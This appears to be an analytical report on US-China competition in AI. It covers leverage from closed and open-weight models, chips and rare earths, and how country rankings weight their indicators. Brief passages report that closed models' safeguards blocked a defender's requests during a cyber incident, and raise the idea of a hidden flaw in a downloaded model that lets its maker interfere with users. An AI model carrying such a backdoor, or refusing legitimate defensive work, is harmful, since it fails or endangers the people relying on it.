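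A company may sensibly keep its American supplier and still prepare for a cut-off. Suppose a European bank would lose €10 million if its AI model disappeared for 19 days, and a backup would prevent half of that loss. If the bank thinks the chance of a cut-off is 1% a year, the backup is worth €50,000 a year. If it raises its estimate to 5% after seeing what happened to Fable 5, that value rises to €250,000, and a backup that costs €100,000 a year becomes worth buying.

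The bank would keep paying for the American model, so sales figures would not change, but Washington would have lost half its leverage over the bank. The best free backup would often be Chinese, since most of the leading open-weight models are. Each time Washington cuts off access, it therefore makes Chinese models more attractive, even to customers who prefer American ones.

### How much leverage does a downloadable model give?

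The maker of an open-weight model has very little power over people who have already downloaded it. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that governments that want control over their AI should prefer open weights because no vendor can take them away. His much broader claims about the decline of closed models don't fit the American lead on private tests, but his point about control holds regardless of how good the models are.

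A Chinese laboratory could still refuse to release its next model openly, but the damage would depend on what else users could download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed American models at its release, and Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind. A user who had to replace new Chinese models with American open ones would therefore lose less than four months of progress. That would inconvenience most businesses but would hardly be enough to change a government's foreign policy.

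The makers of free models could gain more influence by selling a closed product alongside them. Jin and colleagues compare open AI to Google's Android, which brought many phone makers onto a common platform. Android's code is open, but Google controls the app store and other services that most phone buyers want, and Huawei suffered when it lost them. Alibaba could try a similar approach by giving away Qwen and selling cloud services that work especially well with it. It could then withhold those services, but customers would have the usual reasons to distrust a foreign cloud.

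Free models may also influence users less directly. Developers who learn to work with Qwen may choose it again in their next job, and a model trained in China may repeat official Chinese positions on Taiwan. A hidden flaw could let the model's maker interfere with users' systems, though users can test a downloaded model more thoroughly than one on somebody else's server. Governments therefore have reason to be careful about where they use Chinese models, but these risks give Beijing far less power than Washington exercised over Fable 5.

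### A Chinese model on American chips in the Gulf

On 23 November the United States agreed to let Qatar buy up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, the state's AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. If QAI downloaded Qwen, ran it on its Nvidia chips and sold the service to Qatari hospitals, Sacks's 80% test would not determine whether those hospitals count as customers of the American stack or the Chinese one.

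| Layer | Who supplies it | What the supplier earns | What its government could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Tens of thousands of dollars per chip | New chips, repairs and software updates |
| Data centre | QAI | Fees from the hospitals | For Qatar, the service itself |
| Model | Alibaba | Nothing, unless QAI buys support | Future versions |

Nearly all the foreign revenue in this case goes to American companies and their suppliers. The department values the chips at "tens of billions of dollars", which means at least $20 billion, or over $65,000 per chip if Qatar buys all of them. The deal lasts about two years, so one small country would pay nearly $10 billion a year, almost as much as the worldwide revenue of all Chinese models combined.

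China couldn't have made Qatar the same offer. If the 300,000 chips are as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, they would equal nearly 1.2 million H100s, well above Huawei's entire output for the year.

The United States also has more leverage in this case. QAI could replace Qwen with an American open model and keep the same chips, but it has nowhere else to get so many chips. Washington has used that leverage to set conditions on who may enter the data centres, who may use them remotely, and how their operators check customers. Its power is limited because chips already in Qatar would keep working if the two governments fell out, but the American operators of the other 200,000 would have to obey an order to stop serving someone.

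American rules make it harder for Alibaba to earn money from this market than to give its model away. The November rule depends on where the company receiving the compute is headquartered, so going by Morrison Foerster's summary, it shouldn't apply when a Qatari company runs Qwen for Qatari hospitals. But if Alibaba itself rented more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute in Qatar to sell Qwen as a service, exporters would need a licence for the chips. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, a data centre needs American permission if it later starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit.

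If a foreign customer runs a Chinese model such as Qwen on Nvidia chips, Nvidia sells as many chips as it would if the model were American, but Anthropic and OpenAI lose a customer. "American technology" therefore covers companies whose interests differ. For the American state, the chips seem to matter most today, because they bring in the most money and are the hardest to replace. China would be in a better position if Huawei could export large numbers of chips in the 2030s and Qwen ran well on them, because customers who already used Qwen could then change their chips without changing their model.

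### Minerals, magnets and batteries

China's strongest leverage comes from physical goods. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties, and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. Robots, drones and hard drives need those magnets. China also makes around three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, which data centres use for backup power.

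Beijing has used this leverage successfully. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop production. In October it announced much wider controls, which also covered some batteries and battery materials. The next month, as part of a truce, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year and Washington suspended its rule extending export blacklists to companies' subsidiaries. There is no public evidence that Washington has used a frontier model to win a comparable concession from Beijing.

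The difference lies mostly in how quickly a customer can find a replacement.

| What the supplier withholds | What the customer still has | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | Other companies' models | Days to months |
| The next open-weight model | The version it downloaded | Days to weeks |
| New advanced chips | The chips it has installed | Many years |
| Rare-earth magnets | Its stockpile | Several years |

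Even this leverage weakens with use. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and built up stocks. The Chinese share of its imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over around ten years, though Japan still depended on China. The American government is trying to do the same. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, but new mines and refineries will take a long time to build.

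### What other countries want

Most governments want good AI at a reasonable price and some assurance that neither Washington nor Beijing can take it away. They are not trying to choose between the two. In a statement published by the Science Media Center after the Fable 5 shutdown and summarized by The Decoder, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, and that it doesn't require self-sufficiency.

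The researchers disagree about how to achieve this. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a large joint investment in European models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

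Röttger's approach seems more realistic for the next few years. ASML's lithography machines already give Europe leverage. If Washington cut off European access to American models, European governments could threaten to delay shipments of them, although that would hurt Europe's own chip supply too. Having its own frontier model would make Europe more independent, but building one would take compute that Europe doesn't have, and most of the chips would come from Nvidia anyway.

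Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing them. He thinks Europe needs several providers. A government could start by keeping copies of the best available models and enough compute to run them for essential services. Britain has gone further on hardware with a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, which its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned in his response to the Fable 5 shutdown.

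Countries that want large numbers of advanced chips have less room to bargain. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in 2025, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has its own reasons to monitor data centres, but Washington also wanted these steps. The Commerce Department has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting. Malaysia is probably the best current example of AI exports changing another government's behaviour. The leverage came from chips rather than models, because Malaysia can let its companies download Qwen for free.

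## Indicators that would tell the three views apart

Researchers, consultants and journalists have ranked countries by combining measures of AI into a single score. The United States is far ahead in some rankings and tenth in one, mainly because the rankings use different measures and weights. A single score also can't show which view of geopolitical advantage is right. Results that only one view predicts would be a better test.

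### How existing scorecards set their weights

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scores the United States at 68.1 out of 100 and China at 59.4. Research and industry each count for 20% of the score, technical performance and talent for 15% each, and science, policy and "social impact" (how far AI has spread into daily life) for 10% each.

Policy accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point American lead, because Li and Yin consider American AI governance more mature. None of the three views treats mature governance as a main source of power. If we drop policy and scale up the other weights, the lead falls to 5.7 points. China is ahead only on social impact, by 7.0 points to 4.1. China would overtake the United States if social impact counted for more than 31% of the total, a weight that someone who holds the deployment view might think reasonable.

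Rhodium Group scores eight layers of the AI stack from 0 to 4, based mostly on market shares, so a 98% share earns 3.9. The equally weighted average is 1.7 for China and 1.3 for the United States. The United States leads by 2.3 to 1.25 if only chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications are counted. China leads by 2.2 to 0.3 in the other four layers, which are raw materials, energy, networks and devices. Rhodium includes these because it expects AI to move into machines and factories. Including them makes sense for the 2030s, but they would matter less in a crisis next year.

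The comparison also depends on whether partners' companies count as American. Adding partners such as Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the EU raises the American side's average from 1.3 to about 2.2, which puts it ahead of China. In semiconductors, the United States alone scores 0.7, barely above China's 0.6, because Rhodium scores manufacturing, equipment and materials but leaves out chip design, Nvidia's main business.

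The consultancy BCG (2026) compares countries on six "enablers" of AI: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It averages several measures within each enabler, and none of the 19 measures covers how widely people use AI. The capability of a country's best models is one of six measures of intellectual property, so it would make up less than 3% of the total if the six enablers counted equally.

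BCG measures compute partly by the capacity of all data centres, including those that don't run AI. The United States has over 50 gigawatts and China has 31. The other measure is access to advanced chips, for which the lowest mark is 0.5 out of 1. Even with that mark, China would score about 0.56 on compute, compared with 1 for the United States. Yet BCG cites an estimate that America has eight times as much AI compute as China. This way of scoring may be why BCG finds China closing the gap in compute while Epoch AI finds the American share of new AI compute still rising.

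*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford ranks 36 countries on 42 measures. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the team used the medians. The United States scored 70.06 for 2023 and China 40.17. The gap widened to 78.60 against 36.95 in a later edition, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Stanford counts social media posts about AI but leaves out the share of businesses using it, because too few countries have comparable surveys. Fattorini and colleagues warn that the rankings depend heavily on the weights, which users can change with sliders. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* from Harvard's Belfer Center also has sliders. Users can move them to see how much the weights matter, but can't learn from them which weights are right.

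The ranking that puts the United States tenth comes from Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the telecoms trade press that puts China first. It gives equal weight to six areas, including electricity, connectivity and the use of AI in production. With more weight on AI and compute, the United States rises to third. The scores rest partly on the publication's own judgements, but the index sensibly discounts unfinished infrastructure, giving full credit to working infrastructure, half to projects under construction, a quarter to funded projects and none to announcements.

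Fierce Network reports that a revision based on newer labour statistics cut China's figure from 567 factory robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers to 166, although its total of about 2 million robots did not change. Rhodium Group says China is about to pass Singapore as the world leader in robots per person, but Singapore has 818 per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

### Five measures and two rankings

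We can build a small index from figures in earlier sections, plus Rhodium's count of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each measure, the leader scores 100, and the other country's score is its value as a percentage of the leader's.

| Measure | Source | US | China | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending, 2026 | Rhodium Group | $800 billion | $139 billion | 100 | 17 |
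| Share of new AI compute since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72% | 10% | 100 | 14 |
| Score on a private coding test, spring 2026 | CAISI | 78% | 44% | 100 | 56 |
| AI users of working age, early 2026 | Microsoft | 69 million | 160 million | 43 | 100 |
| Share of model downloads, 2025 | Rhodium Group | 31% | 41% | 76 | 100 |
| **Average of all five** | | | | **84** | **57** |
| **Average of the last three** | | | | **73** | **85** |

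Both averages are defensible. Equal weights are the usual choice when nobody has a good reason to prefer one measure to another. But spending and compute matter largely because they lead to better models, which the index already counts. That is a reason to leave them out, and doing so puts China ahead.

The choice of measures can matter as much as the weights. If we use the share of people who use AI instead of the number, the average of the last three becomes 92 for the United States and 69 for China. Measuring foreign demand by revenue instead of downloads would also favour the United States. Anyone building an index should therefore choose the measures and weights before seeing the scores, as CAISI did with its tests of DeepSeek.

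### Why inputs should lose weight

If American companies spend another $10 billion on chips and train a better model with them, the United States gains on spending, compute and models, so the same money can count three times. With equal weights, these three linked measures make up 60% of the index.

Fierce Network tries to avoid this by counting data centres in its score for productive use only if separate evidence shows that the AI is being used in the economy. But it still counts a country's electricity in one area and the data centres that run on it in another.

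Before a model exists, compute is one of the best guides to how good it will be. Once people have tested the model, its score already reflects what compute contributed, along with any gains from distillation or better algorithms. An analyst who then marks the model down because its developer had few chips is substituting a forecast for the test result.

Tests are imperfect too, so inputs should keep a little weight. If a forecast based on compute has a typical error of *a* months, a test result has a typical error of *b* months, and the errors are independent, the best weight for the forecast is

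*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

Suppose a forecast based on compute puts China 13 months behind, with a typical error of five months, while tests show a lag of seven months, with a typical error of 1.5 months. The forecast then gets about 8% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 7.5 months. If the tests were as unreliable as the forecast, each would get half the weight and the estimate would be ten months.

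Spending on chips that have not arrived deserves more weight because no current model reflects it. On the deployment view, compute also matters in itself, so an index could include the chips that serve users in its deployment measure and leave out those laboratories have already used for training.

### Results that only one view predicts

On the frontier view, a country with the best models should get better results in cyber, military affairs and science even if few of its people use AI. On the deployment view, productivity should rise most where AI use is widest, whichever model people use. On the market view, a third country's policies should follow those of the country that supplies its AI.

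The market view is the hardest to test, but CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 184 projects in which governments are trying to build their own AI. Researchers could test the prediction by recording who supplies each project and checking whether the buyer's policies later moved towards the supplier's.

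The delays in the table are rough judgements.

| View and prediction | Series and source | Expected delay | What else could explain it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier:** defenders with the best models secure software first | Vulnerable machines by country (Shadowserver Foundation), compared with model rank (CAISI, UK AISI) | 3 to 12 months | More repair staff; models that refuse to help | Defenders with models six months older do just as well |
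| **Frontier:** discoveries come first from users of the best models | Discoveries that other laboratories have confirmed, by model used (scientific journals) | 1 to 5 years | Better laboratories or more funding | Similar laboratories with older models discover as much |
| **Deployment:** output per hour rises most where AI use is widest | Productivity by industry (US Bureau of Labor Statistics), compared with AI use (US Census Bureau) | 2 to 10 years | Firms that were already improving adopt AI first | Only users of the best models gain |
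| **Market:** buyers' policies move towards the supplier's | Suppliers of government AI projects (CNAS, with suppliers added), compared with later laws and votes (official records) | 1 to 5 years | Governments buy from countries they already favour | Policies don't change after a switch of supplier |

The frontier view could also predict military results, such as how well forces perform in exercises, but armed forces rarely publish them.

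### What the first results look like

Zhou Hongyi of the Chinese security company 360 made a strong version of the frontier view's cyber prediction when he said Claude Mythos Preview had put China under "one-way transparency", meaning the United States could see China's weaknesses while China couldn't see America's. If he was right, vulnerable machines in the United States should have become rarer relative to those in China after April 2026, until Chinese defenders got a similar model. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, publishes the counts needed to check this.

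The counts alone wouldn't settle the question, because the best model isn't always available to the people who need it. According to Rhodium, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face first asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, running on its own machines. A fair test would compare the best models that defenders can use. The repairs that followed the release of Mythos to Anthropic's partners are also some evidence against the simplest version of the frontier view, since having staff to make the repairs seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

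Rhodium says that Mythos became good at hacking because its general abilities improved, without being deliberately trained on cyber data. It suggests the same could happen next in biology, chemistry and materials science, which would support the frontier view. So far the evidence from science is weak. Li and Yin score China only 3% below the United States on AI for science but 23% below on technical performance. If scientific results closely followed model quality, the two gaps should be more similar. But Li and Yin acknowledge that their data don't fully capture even the new models of 2024.

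For the deployment view, the best test may be within the United States, where firms can choose between American and Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. Rhodium reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, even as its developers used far more tokens, partly by making cheap Chinese models the default for its engineers. Suppose researchers followed three groups of similar firms for three years and got one of these results:

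- **Deployment view:** output per hour rises by 6% with the best model, 6% with a cheaper one and 2% without AI.
- **Frontier view:** it rises by 6%, 2% and 2%.
- **Both partly right:** it rises by 6%, 4% and 2%, so half the benefit comes from using any AI and half from using the best.

According to Rhodium, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has argued that the most advanced capabilities may matter less in consumer products but are essential for businesses, where better models bring higher productivity. The firms should therefore be sorted by the kind of work they do, because a study that covered only chatbots for shoppers would probably favour the deployment view.

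Token counts are a poor substitute for measures of productivity. BCG projected that China would process over half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. But Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost $1.71 per million tokens, while GPT-5.5 cost $11.25. Chinese users could therefore process over six times as many tokens for the same money, even if they got no more work done.

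### Which came first, the friendship or the purchase?

Governments may buy American AI because they are already friendly to the United States. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI, so governments choose their dependencies and diversify them where they can. If so, a government's policy shapes its dependence as well as being shaped by it. The best evidence that dependence changes policy would come from countries whose policies changed after they switched suppliers for an unrelated reason, such as a chip shortage.

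Rhodium scores countries from −5 (closest to China) to 5 (closest to the United States). This measure already includes trade dependence and exposure to each side's export controls, so testing the market view by comparing the score with dependence on American AI would partly mean comparing dependence with itself.

Radio policy is a better example, because governments had to make a choice. The United States reserved the whole 6 GHz band for Wi-Fi, while China set aside the upper part for mobile networks. Rhodium reports that Brazil, India and countries across the EU signalled in 2025 that they would follow China. European firms depend heavily on American cloud services, and India increasingly chooses suppliers from outside China. Neither dependence on American technology nor distance from Chinese suppliers led these countries to copy American policy, which counts against a broad version of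 the market view. However, the decision was about mobile networks, and Washington did not threaten to cut off any country's access to AI over it.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, offer a method that would help measure dependence. They compare the number of papers two countries write together with the number expected from each country's total. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but those papers made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's. AI sales need the same correction. America sells to nearly everyone, so a large American share of a country's market doesn't show that the country depends on the United States more than others do.

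Gallo and colleagues also found that Poland, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China in AI research and further from the United States between 2000 and 2021, even though all three remained close US security partners. Writing papers together is a much weaker tie than relying on another country's chips, but the result shows that technological and political ties can move in different directions.

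### An 18-month American lead with twice the use in China

Suppose American models are 18 months ahead, but twice as many people use AI in China. Suppose also that the value of the latest model to each user doubles every *d* months. An American user then gets 2^(18/*d*) times as much value as a Chinese user. Since China has twice as many users, America's total gain is 2^(18/*d*)/2 times China's.

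| Value per user doubles every | America's total gain compared with China's |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.7 times |
| 2 years | 0.8 times |
| 18 months | Equal |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 4 times |

The United States would gain more than China if the value of models doubled in under 18 months; otherwise, China would gain more. With today's American lead of 6.5 months and Microsoft's estimate of 2.3 Chinese users for every American one, that threshold falls to under five and a half months.

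A model's value may not grow as fast as the length of the tasks it can do. In cyber, task length has doubled every few months, but a model that can work for two days instead of one isn't necessarily worth twice as much to someone writing emails. Revenue per user, corrected for changes in price, would give a rough idea of how fast value is growing.

The total also matters little in a cyber conflict. An 18-month lead would give American defenders time for six 90-day repair periods before China had an equally good model. The United States would be in the stronger position, provided its defenders could use the model and make the repairs. If American forces took 20 months to put a model into service and Chinese forces took six, the 18-month laboratory lead would leave American forces four months ahead.

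Using twice as much AI at home would give China no direct influence over other countries. On the market view, we would still need to know whose AI those countries had bought and how easily they could replace it. So in this case I would expect the United States to have the advantage in a short cyber conflict, and China to gain more economically unless models were improving very fast.

### Equal models with 80% of compute in America

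With 80% of the world's AI compute in America, the United States would have at least four times as much as China. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a fourfold advantage should produce a lead of about six months. In this case there is no lead, so holders of the frontier view would have to explain why.

Chinese and American models might appear equal because Chinese laboratories are distilling American models, or because American laboratories are keeping their best models private. If distillation is responsible, a gap should open after American companies stop it. If American laboratories are holding models back, outside testers with access to the private models should already find a gap. If neither gap appeared and the models stayed equal for several years, that would be strong evidence against the claim that more compute brings a lasting lead.

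On the deployment view, the United States could run four times as many copies of a model as China if both countries' models needed the same amount of compute to run and both countries used the same share of their chips to serve users. If American companies instead used 60% of their compute for research and Chinese companies used 20%, the American advantage in compute for users would fall to two to one.

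Chinese models might also need less computation to run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that the largest American models had 800 billion *active parameters*, the ones a model uses for each token, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. Rhodium puts the later Kimi K3 at 50 to 100 billion. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so a model with 100 billion needs about an eighth as much as one with 800 billion. With a quarter of America's compute, China could then process twice as many tokens as America.

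That advantage would disappear if the Chinese model were open-weight, because American companies could run it on their own chips and would again have four times the capacity. They would benefit from that capacity only if enough firms had a use for it.

On the market view, chips would matter more if Chinese models matched American ones. Foreign customers could replace an American model with a Chinese one without losing quality, so Washington would gain little by threatening to withhold models. It could still withhold chips and cloud services, so I would give the United States the advantage, but a much smaller one than its 80% share of compute suggests.

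### How the weights depend on time and pace

The weight given to each indicator should depend on when the advantage has to matter. In a crisis within a year, countries would rely mostly on the models and chips they already had, because new spending would arrive too late. Over about three years, compute and spending deserve more weight because they help predict the next models. Over 15 years, widespread use of AI deserves the most weight because it has time to raise economic growth.

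Faster AI progress makes a lead in models more valuable. If the value of models doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes the leader's model 1.2 times as valuable to each user. If it doubles every six months, the same lead makes the leader's model twice as valuable. Progress that fast would also make a 15-year forecast much less useful, since the technology could change completely in two or three years.

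The table applies three illustrative sets of weights to the five-measure index.

| | Crisis within a year | Three years, fast progress | 15 years, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Compute | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Models | 70% | 25% | 10% |
| Users | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Downloads | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **US score** | **92** | **92** | **61** |
| **China score** | **61** | **42** | **87** |

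China's lead in the last column depends on measuring AI use by the number of users. If it were measured by the share of people who use AI, the United States would lead by 95 to 58, although Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low. For forecasts that far ahead, better data on AI use in China would help more than another test of which country has the best model.

An index for the 2030s should also include what each country can make for itself. China's hold over rare earths deserves a lot of weight for the rest of this decade, because new mines outside China take about eight years to develop, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Rhodium cites. That hold should get less weight in a forecast for 2040 if the United States and its allies start enough mines and refineries now.
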